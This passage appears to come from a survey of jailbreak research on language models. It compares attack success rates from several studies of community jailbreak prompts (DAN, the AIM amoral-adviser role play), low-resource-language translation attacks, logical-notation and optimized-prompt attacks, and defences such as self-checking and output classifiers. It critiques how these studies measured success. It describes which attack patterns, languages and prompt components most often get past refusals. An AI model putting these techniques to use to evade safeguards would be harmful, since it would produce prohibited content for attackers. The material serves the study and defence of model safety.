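Most of the 55 prompts either worked on nearly everything or failed most of the time, so few can have had an ASR near the average of 68.5%. On GPT-3.5, 15 had an ASR above 95% and another 22 were above 80%. For the average to be 68.5%, the remaining 18 can't have averaged more than about 32%.

The average is the chance of success for someone who picks one of these prompts at random and tries it once. It understates the risk from users who try several. Someone who picked three different prompts at random would have a 97% chance of getting at least one of the 37 that worked more than 80% of the time.

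The best prompt's ASR is closer to what a determined user could expect, because people share the prompts that work. On GPT-3.5, that prompt failed about three times in 1,950 attempts. Five prompts had an ASR above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. One such prompt in circulation is a serious problem for a developer, even if all the others fail.

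The best rate is the highest of 55 results, so it favours any prompt whose answers the judge wrongly counts as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about choosing the highest-scoring of many answers.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers report the average and the best rate together, along with a measure of how far apart they are:

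sensitivity = (best ASR − average ASR) / best ASR

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the average jailbreak prompt's success rate on GPT-3.5 was 31% lower than the best prompt's. On Dolly it was only 7% lower, because Dolly rarely refused and nearly any prompt worked.

Maple and colleagues also recommend reporting the combined success rate for all tested versions of an attack. They tested an attack in which one model rewrites prompts for another. Against a small model, Mistral-7B, the best of their three templates succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. On GPT-3.5, the best community prompt succeeded so often that the others could add almost nothing. But it succeeded on only 53.3% of the pornography questions on PaLM 2, so a second prompt might have got answers to some of the rest.

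Lesser-known prompts can work too. Shen and colleagues drew 129 prompts at random from outside the large clusters and tested them on GPT-3.5. They report an average attack success rate of 64.4%, although the 13 scenario rates in their table average 62.4%. Sixteen of the prompts had success rates above 95%, and eight of those came from Discord. Training a model to refuse only the 11 best-known families would not have blocked these prompts unless the training happened to generalize.

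### Liu and colleagues' comparison of prompt types

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested which kinds of jailbreak prompt work best. They took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat and wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight prohibited uses. They sent each combination of prompt and question five times to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 messages, and judged the answers by hand.

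The researchers sorted the 78 prompts into three types. Pretending keeps the question but puts it in a new setting, such as a role-playing game. Attention shifting turns it into a different task, such as continuing a text or predicting the output of a program. Privilege escalation tells the model that it is in a mode without the usual limits. A prompt can belong to several types, and 76 of them used pretending.

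Within these types, the researchers distinguished ten patterns. Prompts that simulate a jailbreak succeeded most often (93.5%), followed by prompts that have ChatGPT imitate a superior model (93.3%). Prompts that present the question as part of a program succeeded least often (69.0%), because ChatGPT sometimes explained the program instead of answering.

Some of these rates are based on very few prompts. The 93.5% comes from 400 attempts, which is only two prompts on one model, since 40 questions with five repeats make 200 attempts per prompt. The 69.0% also comes from two prompts. The 87.4% for character role play is much more reliable because it comes from 70 prompts. The comparison therefore reflects a few individual prompts more than the patterns they represent.

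Liu and colleagues also compared versions of the DAN prompt. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. Liu and colleagues attribute version 5.0's failures to OpenAI's efforts to block it. This is plausible, but the later versions may also have been better written, and a single round of tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

For GPT-4, they report a rise from 29.0% without jailbreak prompts to 74.6% with them. (Their text gives 87.2% for GPT-4, but according to their tables that is the rate for GPT-3.5.) As in the larger experiment, some of the questions distort the comparison, because GPT-4 answered every question about political campaigning and government decisions with or without a jailbreak prompt. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had put no restrictions on either topic. Without these two categories, the rate rises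 from 5.3% to 66.1%, a considerably larger increase.

The prompts didn't reduce the answers about political campaigning at all, while those chosen by Shen and colleagues did. One likely reason is that JailbreakChat mostly collected prompts meant for any question, whereas ten of the 55 prompts in Shen and colleagues' experiment came from the two clusters found only on FlowGPT, where many prompts are stories with a single purpose.

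### Why Yu and colleagues found much lower rates

For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues collected 448 prompts from Reddit, Discord, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat and GitHub, leaving out any with negative votes. They wrote 161 questions on six subjects: harmful instructions, hate speech, explicit content, misinformation, sensitive information and malware. To save money, they tested only a sample of the possible combinations of prompts and questions, and collected five answers to each.

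Six trained annotators scored the answers 0 for a refusal, 1 for a reply with almost nothing useful, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed one. Two people scored each answer, and a third decided if they disagreed. The researchers then calculated the success rate, which is the share of all answers that scored above 0, and the expected maximum harmfulness, which is the highest of the five scores for each question, averaged over all questions.

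For example, a prompt might get five refusals to one question, and four refusals and a general answer to another. Its success rate would be 10%, because one answer in ten was not a refusal. Its expected maximum harmfulness would be 1, the average of the highest scores for the two questions, 0 and 2. The second measure estimates what someone would get by asking five times and keeping the best answer.

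| | Shen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55, from 11 large clusters | 78, from JailbreakChat | 448, from forums, websites and GitHub |
| Questions | 390 in 13 scenarios | 40 in 8 scenarios | 161 on 6 subjects |
| Judge | ChatGLM | The researchers | Six annotators |
| What counts as success | Answering the question | Giving prohibited content | Anything except a refusal |
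| Average ASR | 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 87.2% on GPT-3.5, 74.6% on GPT-4 | 20% to 29% by prompt type, over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 |

Yu and colleagues found a much lower success rate, even though their definition of success was the most generous of the three. Their questions explain some of the gap, because they left out subjects such as legal advice, which the models answered freely. But in the six low-baseline scenarios from the larger experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together had an average ASR of 54%, about twice the rate Yu and colleagues found.

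The prompts may account for some of the remaining difference. A collection of 448 could contain more ineffective prompts than a selection from the largest clusters, but the 129 prompts from outside those clusters did nearly as well, and the voting rule should have removed some of the worst. The most likely explanation is that Yu and colleagues tested newer versions of the models. They don't specify which snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they used, but prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 in March 2023 mostly failed on its November version. If so, the low success rates reflect OpenAI's progress in blocking jailbreaks as much as the quality of the prompts.

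The studies' results are more consistent on which prompts work. Yu and colleagues had the most success with prompts that combine several strategies (29%) and with those that simulate another AI model or a special mode (27%). These overlap with the two most successful patterns in Liu and colleagues' study. Prompts that dictate the form of the answer, including those that use program code, were least successful, at 20%, which also matches the earlier result. Both studies found GPT-4 more resistant than GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues found no difference on average, but their results match the other two studies once the six scenarios with low baselines are separated from the rest.

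The experiments' results differed on sexual content. Yu and colleagues found it the hardest subject to jailbreak, with success rates between 4% and 16%, but GPT-3.5 answered 84% of the pornography questions in the largest experiment. Those questions probably required less explicit answers, since GPT-3.5 had answered most of them without any jailbreak prompt.

Yu and colleagues also looked for prompts that worked on all three models and all six subjects. They found four with an average success rate above 50% and an expected maximum harmfulness above 1. They write that these prompts often produced detailed answers, but 1 is a low threshold on a scale that ends at 3. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, more than a quarter of the 55 tested prompts had success rates above 95%.

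### Whether longer prompts work better

The papers appear to contradict each other on whether longer prompts work better. Shen and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.156 between a prompt's length and its ASR. They did not count it as a finding because the p-value was 0.257, meaning that a correlation at least as strong would turn up about a quarter of the time if length made no difference. Yu and colleagues used the same method, found a correlation of 0.264 with a p-value below 0.001, and concluded that longer prompts work better.

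Sample size probably explains the difference. With only 55 prompts, a measured correlation of 0.156 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.4, a range that includes the other result. With 448 prompts, even 0.156 would have been clearly significant. Both studies are consistent with a real but small effect, in which length explains well under a tenth of the variation in success.

Prompt length may also reflect prompt type. In the collection by Yu and colleagues, prompts that simulate another AI averaged 434 tokens and those that dictate the form of the answer averaged 156, so comparing long and short prompts partly means comparing types. Length is not the same as complexity, either. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* tried many measures of complexity on real conversations and found that most were not strongly correlated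 with one another.

To find out which parts of a prompt matter, Yu and colleagues altered the strongest of their four prompts, a role play, one part at a time and tested each version on requests for misinformation. Changing the characters' names had little effect. Removing either the description of the AI character as immoral or the orders never to refuse cut the success rate almost by half, but shortening these passages reduced it much less. The demand for detail mainly affected how detailed the answers were. In this prompt at least, the content of the instructions mattered more than their length, although repeating them helped.

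### People who wrote their own prompts

A collection of posted jailbreak prompts can't show how hard they are to write, so Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people and asked them to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10 as novices, and the rest as experts. Everyone could try as often as they liked, but each attempt had to be a single message. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write prompts.

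Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, as did 11 of the experts. All of these requests failed, and so did small changes such as telling the model to override its restrictions. Most experts then imitated prompts they knew. Novices tried a wider variety of approaches, and some invented a pretext that the researchers had not seen before, in which the fake story would protect someone from harm. Everyone who used this pretext got at least one detailed answer.

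The experts did better overall, and some novices never succeeded. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, but with 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate one. The task was also easy to disguise, because people have innocent reasons to want an example of fake news, so the results may not carry over to a request for malware.

Finally, the researchers had a language model rewrite 766 of the participants' failed prompts, test each new version and try again, up to 100 times. It succeeded with 729 of them. This is an impressive rate, but some of it may come from the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

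1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. They also tested repeated attempts on Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. When they sent 50 plain harmful requests once each, their language-model judge counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times with the same wording, it counted at least one success for half of them. A fair test of the automatic rewriting would need to resend the original failed prompts just as often.

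## Experiments with requests translated into low-resource languages

In 2023, three research groups tested chatbots with translated requests, and all three got harmful answers more often in other languages than in English. Two of them tested the same snapshot of GPT-4, but one reported a success rate of 79% for low-resource languages and the other 10%. Most of the gap comes from how they counted attempts and which languages they chose. Companies have since replaced all the models in these tests.

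### GPT-4's answers in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues tested the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, then the newest stable version. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, four from each of their resource groups, and to translate GPT-4's answers back into English. They set the model's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. People labelled an answer as a bypass if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one action that would help the user achieve it.

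| Language | Resource group | Bypass | Reject | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | low | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | mid | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | mid | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | mid | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | mid | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
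| Hindi | high | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | high | 3.7% | 93.8% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | high | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.3% |
| Italian | high | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English (no translation) | high | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The weakness is clearer in the refusal rates than in the success rates. GPT-4 refused at least 80% of the requests in every mid- and high-resource language, but fewer than half in each low-resource language. It refused only 4.6% of the Hmong requests, yet Hmong had a lower success rate than Zulu because two thirds of the answers to the Hmong requests were unclear. Excluding unclear answers, the bypass share is 86% for Hmong, 76% for Zulu, 49% for Scots Gaelic and 47% for Guarani. A model with better Hmong and the same safety training might well have given more harmful answers.

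Some of the unclear answers repeated phrases or made no sense. In others, GPT-4 explained what a computer virus is without helping to make one, or took a request for a hacking "script" to be about a play. Yong and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from bad translations and how much from GPT-4's weak command of the languages. They suggested using human translations, and Marx and Dunaiski later ran tests with native speakers.

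Yong and colleagues set a fairly low threshold for counting an answer as a bypass. In one published example, the request in Zulu was for a tool to get around government censorship, and GPT-4 answered that a VPN does this. They also found the harmful answers less detailed than those an English jailbreak prompt produced. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

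The gap also exists in small open models released since then. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages, again using Google Translate. The success rate on Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 8% in the five languages with the most resources, including English, but reached 97% in Zulu and 98% in Scots Gaelic. On Aya Expanse 8B, the average for the five languages with the fewest resources was only about 35%.

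These rates are not directly comparable with the GPT-4 results, because Ifebi and colleagues removed answers that failed an automatic check for coherence, then counted any remaining answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. If Yong and colleagues had counted everything except refusals as a success, their rates would have been 83% for Zulu, 55% for Scots Gaelic, 95% for Hmong and 82% for Guarani.

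### How four languages add up to 79%

The 79% success rate combines the results for the four low-resource languages. With one translation each, the languages averaged 35%, and none had a rate near 79%.

If the four translations succeeded independently of one another, multiplying their failure rates would give the share of requests for which all four failed:

0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840 ≈ 0.16

If attempts in the four languages succeeded independently of one another, at least one would succeed for about 84% of the requests. If the other three languages worked only on requests that also worked in Zulu, the combined rate would be 53%, the same as for Zulu alone. The actual combined rate was 79%, much closer to the result for independent attempts. This suggests that the requests that got through differed a good deal from one language to the next, perhaps because of accidents of translation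 and comprehension.

The combined rates for the mid- and high-resource groups were 22% and 11%, so attacks in low-resource languages succeeded far more often with the same number of attempts. Extra attempts don't explain the gap with English either. If each English request were reworded four times, and each version had an independent 0.96% chance of success (the baseline rate), the combined rate would be below 4%.

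The comparison with jailbreak prompts is less fair. Yong and colleagues also tested AIM, a role-play prompt that has the model play an amoral adviser. AIM had the most votes on JailbreakChat at the time, and it succeeded on 55.8% of the English requests. They concluded that translation worked as well as the strongest jailbreaks or better, but their 79% success rate for translation allows four attempts per request, while AIM had one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens such mismatches to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. With one attempt each, AIM did slightly better than Zulu and much better than the average low-resource language.

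Yong and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between the four translations and four attacks in English. Besides AIM, they tested three English attacks, which had much lower success rates: Base64 encoding (0.2%), requiring an agreeable opening (2.5%) and forbidding refusal wording (11.9%). The four English attacks' combined success rate could be no higher than 70%, even if no request succeeded with more than one of them, so the four translations did better. But OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4 to resist some of the three weaker attacks, and an attacker could have looked for three stronger prompts on JailbreakChat instead.

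A combined rate also depends on how many languages the tester tries. Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages at the time, and testing eight of them instead of four would probably have raised the combined rate without any change in GPT-4.

### MultiJail, with and without a jailbreak prompt

Deng and colleagues began with a trial on ChatGPT, using the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. They used Google Translate to translate 15 requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages, ten for each resource level. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. But the sample was small, and OpenAI had designed the requests to get past safeguards.

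For the main test, the researchers added the 300 requests from Anthropic's dataset, each the first sentence of a conversation rated as harmful, to the earlier 15. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages, three for each resource level, which gave 3,150 prompts including the English originals. The researchers named this set MultiJail and describe it as the first multilingual jailbreak dataset. Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) later found some severe mistranslations, which they report in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*

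The researchers sent each request both on its own and with the AIM jailbreak prompt added in English. Google Translate put the answers into English, and GPT-4 then judged them. In the earlier trial, GPT-4's judgements had agreed closely with human evaluators' (kappa = 0.86).

| Language | Resource level | ChatGPT, plain | GPT-4, plain | ChatGPT, with AIM | GPT-4, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
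| English | high | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Chinese | high | 2.2% | 3.5% | 81.3% | 41.9% |
| Italian | high | 2.9% | 2.5% | 83.2% | 44.4% |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.9% | 4.8% | 81.3% | 34.3% |
| Arabic | medium | 6.0% | 3.5% | 82.5% | 29.8% |
| Korean | medium | 9.8% | 3.8% | 80.0% | 34.9% |
| Thai | medium | 18.1% | 5.1% | 81.9% | 46.7% |
| Bengali | low | 28.3% | 12.7% | 83.2% | 38.4% |
| Swahili | low | 7.9% | 6.3% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
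| Javanese | low | 8.6% | 11.4% | 71.4% | 52.4% |

For plain requests, GPT-4's unsafe rate averaged 3.6% in the three high-resource languages other than English, 4.1% in the medium-resource ones and 10.2% in the low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages. This is true of the averages for both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but ChatGPT did worse in Thai than in Swahili or Javanese.

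The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap, even though Yong and colleagues reported 79% and Deng and colleagues 10.2%. Both tested plain requests on the same GPT-4 snapshot in Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali, and the average over these languages was 6.1% for Yong and colleagues and 5.5% for Deng and colleagues. Allowing only one attempt per request reduces the 79% to 35%. The choice of languages probably explains much of the remaining difference, since Zulu has a far smaller share of Common Crawl than Swahili, which has a smaller share than Bengali.

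Human translation probably doesn't explain it, because ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.2% to 11.2% when Deng and colleagues used machine translations instead.

Adding AIM changed the results far more than changing the language did. On ChatGPT, AIM raised the unsafe rate in English from 0.6% to 72.1%, and also translating the request raised it to an average of 80.9%. The resource level no longer made much difference, with averages of 81.9%, 81.5% and 79.4% for high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak prompt dominates the model's decision, so the language has little effect.

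On GPT-4, AIM in English raised the unsafe rate by about 27 percentage points and translation alone raised it by about five, but together they raised it by about 40, to 40.7%. Combining them also had a larger effect in Italian, which isn't a low-resource language. Italian requests almost never succeeded by themselves, but with AIM they succeeded 44.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% for English requests with AIM.

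Translating the AIM jailbreak prompt along with the request weakened the attack. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT didn't fully understand the long instructions in those languages. If so, an English jailbreak prompt with a translated request works better because the model understands the instructions well but is less likely to recognize the request as forbidden.

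The AIM results also show how much a success rate depends on the rest of the test. In English, on the same GPT-4 snapshot, AIM succeeded on 55.8% of requests in Yong and colleagues' study and 28.3% in Deng and colleagues' study, although the two studies had almost identical baselines. The studies used different requests and different judges, and either difference could explain the gap.

### Combined rates in MultiJail

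Deng and colleagues also calculated the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one language. For plain requests, it was 44.8% on ChatGPT and 27.3% on GPT-4. With AIM, it was 99.4% and 79.05%.

The last figure is almost identical to the 79.04% from Yong and colleagues, but the match is a coincidence. Yong and colleagues used plain requests in four low-resource languages, while the last figure comes from requests with a jailbreak prompt in languages at every resource level.

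If the nine attempts had been independent, the rates in the table would have given GPT-4 combined rates of about 43% for plain requests and 99% with AIM. The actual rates are much lower, especially with AIM, where about a fifth of the requests never got an unsafe answer in any language. GPT-4 apparently refused some requests consistently, whatever the language. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated what an attacker could achieve, much more so than for the four languages that Yong and colleagues combined.

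### Training a model to refuse in more languages

The researchers also tested plain requests on three open models. Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to only 2.8% of the non-English requests on average, but 22.5% of its answers were invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57.1% of the requests in English and 37.3% in the other languages. About a third of its answers in those other languages were invalid, so the lower rate doesn't show that it was safer in them.

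The third model, SeaLLM-v2, was made for Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of the Thai requests and 6.0% of the Javanese ones, lower rates than either ChatGPT or GPT-4. But it gave unsafe answers to 26.0% of the Bengali requests and 30.5% of the Swahili ones. Training in particular languages seems to have helped mostly in those languages.

Deng and colleagues then tried to make ChatGPT safer with extra training. They gave it a few English examples, had it write more like them, and had it translate these into the nine other languages. Of the examples it wrote, 30% were unsafe requests with suitable replies and the rest were ordinary questions with answers. Training on the resulting 500 pairs cut the average unsafe rate by more than half for plain requests, from 10.2% to 4.0%, but by only about a quarter with the AIM jailbreak prompt, from 80.9% to 60.0%.

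In a smaller test, the training reduced accuracy on two multilingual sets of general questions, from 46.7% with no safety examples in the training data to 41.4% when they made up 30% of it and 35.3% when they made up all of it. The researchers think the short refusals in the training data may partly explain the drop.

### XSafety and widely spoken languages

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) asked in *All Languages Matter* whether the problem also affects widely spoken languages. Their dataset, XSafety, has 2,800 items in each of ten languages, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. They took 13 of the issues from a Chinese benchmark and the other from an English one. They avoided the popular datasets from OpenAI and Anthropic because the models they tested might have seen them in training.

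The researchers removed items tied to Chinese culture and ran the rest through Google Translate. Professional translators proofread the results twice, changing 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. They also adapted items that wouldn't convey the same harm in another culture. The researchers then inspected a random 10% of the items and accepted more than 99% of those. The proofreading cost $3,000, which is modest for 28,000 items but far more than machine translation alone.

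| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Spanish | 8.5% | 14.3% | 20.7% | 11.2% |
| Arabic | 9.2% | 17.4% | not supported | 56.6% |
| Russian | 12.5% | 14.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| French | 13.7% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| German | 14.7% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| Hindi | 18.3% | 17.0% | 36.5% | 63.2% |
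| Japanese | 21.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 21.9% | not supported | 81.6% |

English had the lowest unsafe rate for every model. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was much lower than PaLM 2's in English but only slightly lower on average in the other languages (15.9% compared with 18.7%), so its English result was a poor guide to its safety in those languages.

Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-3's training data as a guide to ChatGPT's, note that ChatGPT was generally least safe in the languages with the least training data. Bengali fits this pattern well, but the pattern is only rough. Arabic made up just 0.03% of GPT-3's training data and French 1.82%, yet ChatGPT was safer in Arabic than in French.

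The unsafe rates in XSafety differ somewhat from attack success rates because many of the items aren't forbidden requests. Some are insults or expressions of despair that call for a careful reply. ChatGPT did worst on a set of multiple-choice questions about physical safety, where a wrong answer may show poor understanding rather than a failure to refuse.

The judge, ChatGPT, probably also raised some of the rates of unsafe answers. It had to label each answer safe or unsafe, with no category for nonsense. Vicuna's rate of 81.6% in Bengali may include many meaningless answers, because Deng and colleagues classed 74.6% of the Bengali answers from a version of Vicuna as invalid. When people checked 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2, they rated 9.3% of ChatGPT's Hindi answers unsafe, compared with the judge's 13.6%, but English was still the safest language.

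Wang and colleagues reduced the gap by telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. Its average unsafe rate on three of the issues fell from 16.8% to 9.7% across Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French. The drop was large for Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) but small for Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%). This fits the idea that ChatGPT's safety training worked mainly through English. However, any reminder to think first might have helped, and the researchers don't report results for a version of the instruction that doesn't mention English.

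### Whether jailbreaks carry over between languages

Deng and colleagues had tested only one jailbreak prompt. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two researcher-made attacks on six newer models in ten languages. They used all of AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, a broader collection of harmful requests. One attack rewrites the request in logical notation. The other adds a prompt that its designers optimized against GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged the answers in their original languages, and native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili.

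The table gives average unsafe rates on AdvBench. The first figure in each pair is for the high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese) and the second for the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu).

| Model | Plain requests | Logical notation | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% / 0.3% | 56.1% / 51.1% | 18.2% / 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% / 0.8% | 5.7% / 9.4% | 24.4% / 26.3% |
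| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% / 25.2% | 57.1% / 46.3% | 47.4% / 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% / 40.3% | 65.0% / 38.0% | 90.7% / 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1% / 21.3% | 43.0% / 41.0% | 99.2% / 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7% / 38.3% | 61.7% / 52.1% | 98.5% / 81.1% |

Translation alone no longer worked on the two commercial models, at least in these languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8% of the Bengali requests, while the 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 had answered 13.3% of the same AdvBench requests. The open models still had a large gap.

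Atil and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reverse the usual pattern and make high-resource languages more vulnerable than low-resource ones. They rank the languages by safety for each model and compare the rankings. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe for requests written in logical notation. They attribute the reversal to models interpreting unusual prompts better in languages they handle well.

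The rates only partly support this. With logical notation, the high-resource average was higher on five of the six models. But with the optimized prompt, it was higher only on the three smallest. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were much more vulnerable in the low-resource languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about equally vulnerable in both groups.

This split between models may still fit the explanation, because a small model may fail to follow a complicated prompt in Swahili, while a more capable one can follow it without recognizing the request as forbidden. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Swahili, Qwen2.5 7B scored 35% and GPT-4o scored 73%, where guessing would score 25%. A higher share of invalid answers could also make the small models look safer in low-resource languages, but Atil and colleagues don't report that share.

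Results varied even more between individual languages than between the groups. With the optimized prompt, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 92.5% of the AdvBench requests in Bengali but only 1.9% in Spanish and 2.9% in Turkish. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one of the 520 requests in English but more than half in Chinese, Turkish and Swahili, so testing it only in English would have made the attack look ineffective.

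### Whether defences carry over

Atil and colleagues also tested two defences. The first instructs the model to write an answer, check it against a few safety rules and revise it if necessary. It worked best on the more capable models. In the HarmBench test with the optimized prompt, it reduced GPT-4o's unsafe rate by at least 69% in every language. It also removed nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe answers.

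In Bengali, however, GPT-4o still gave unsafe answers to about 22% of the AdvBench requests after the check, down from 92.5% before it. Across models and attacks, the languages with the most unsafe answers before the defence was added generally still had the most afterwards.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the instruction sometimes raised the unsafe rate. For plain English requests from HarmBench, the rate rose from 11.5% to 27.5%, while in Swahili it fell from 17% to 3%. The researchers suggest that this model isn't good enough at following instructions, but that doesn't explain why the defence worked in Swahili and failed in English.

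The second defence is a small classifier that reads each answer and blocks harmful ones. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, then tested it on other models and on answers to the two attacks. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct (precision) with the share of bad answers that it catches (recall):

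F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best versions of the classifier scored 0.87 on answers to requests in logical notation and 0.89 on answers to the optimized prompt, but only 0.68 on other models' answers to plain requests. The researchers conclude that the classifier generalizes well to unseen jailbreaks. But the comparison makes it look better than it is, because unsafe answers are much more common after an attack. The optimized prompt produced unsafe answers to about 64% of the HarmBench requests, so a classifier that blocked every answer would score about 0.78. For plain requests to the other five models, only about 15% of the answers were unsafe, and nearly half of the answers the best version flagged were acceptable.

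## The same answers scored by different judges

Yong and colleagues counted 43% of GPT-4's answers to Scots Gaelic requests as successful attacks. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly and colleagues reran one of the published examples and found the answers mostly useless. Both groups may be right, because they defined success differently.

### A second look at the Scots Gaelic answers

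The example was a request for instructions to make an explosive. Yong and colleagues had printed only the beginning of GPT-4's answer, which looked like the start of real instructions. Souly and colleagues used the same GPT-4 snapshot and translation service and printed three complete answers, because GPT-4's wording can vary even at a temperature of 0. All three opened much like the original, but the rest was general advice to plan the device, gather materials, build it and test it, which would not have helped anyone make an explosive. Souly and colleagues give no success rate for a larger sample.

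They also unfairly list the paper by Yong and colleagues among those that count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. Yong and colleagues had people label the answers and put nonsense in a separate class. But their threshold for success was low enough that a list of steps with no real content could pass.

The original result is still bad news for a developer who wants to know whether refusals hold, because GPT-4 tried to answer many requests that it refused in English. But 43% is probably much too high as an estimate of how much help an attacker would get. Both groups scored the answers from machine translations, which could have obscured some details.

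### Requests that make poor tests

Souly and colleagues also found faults in the lists of forbidden requests. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for instructions on making a bomb, so one subject counts for nearly 5% of the result. One question that GPT-4 wrote for Shen and colleagues asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Another collection includes a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. Yet another includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should never have seen in training.

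Their own list has 313 questions on six subjects that all five of the usage policies they compared prohibit. They wrote or generated 221 of these and took the rest from earlier lists. They first removed questions about lobbying, government and legal practice, because models nearly always answered them. Then they removed near-duplicates, questions that popular chatbots answered readily, and questions that were vague or unanswerable. Only 35 of Shen and colleagues' 390 questions remained, along with 25 from AdvBench and 3 of the 40 from Liu and colleagues. (The others weren't all faulty, since a good question could drop out for resembling one already on the list.)

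This selection makes the list good for testing jailbreak prompts, because the baseline ASR should be close to zero, but unsuitable for finding subjects where a model's ordinary refusals are weak. Because Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, a high score doesn't show that a model gives attackers anything new.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues examined another list, the 160 questions that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The baseline attack success rate was already 31% on Llama 2 and 52% on Vicuna, and it was above 80% for some subjects. Some of the questions on adult content are about dating-app tips or how subscription sites charge, which no usage policy, reasonably read, would forbid.

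Ten of the 160 questions concern political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's policy at the time and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Many of the questions ask whether the model can do something, so a model that says yes and asks for details could count as jailbroken without writing any campaign material. These questions therefore don't support the conclusion by Chu and colleagues that political activities were the subject most open to jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

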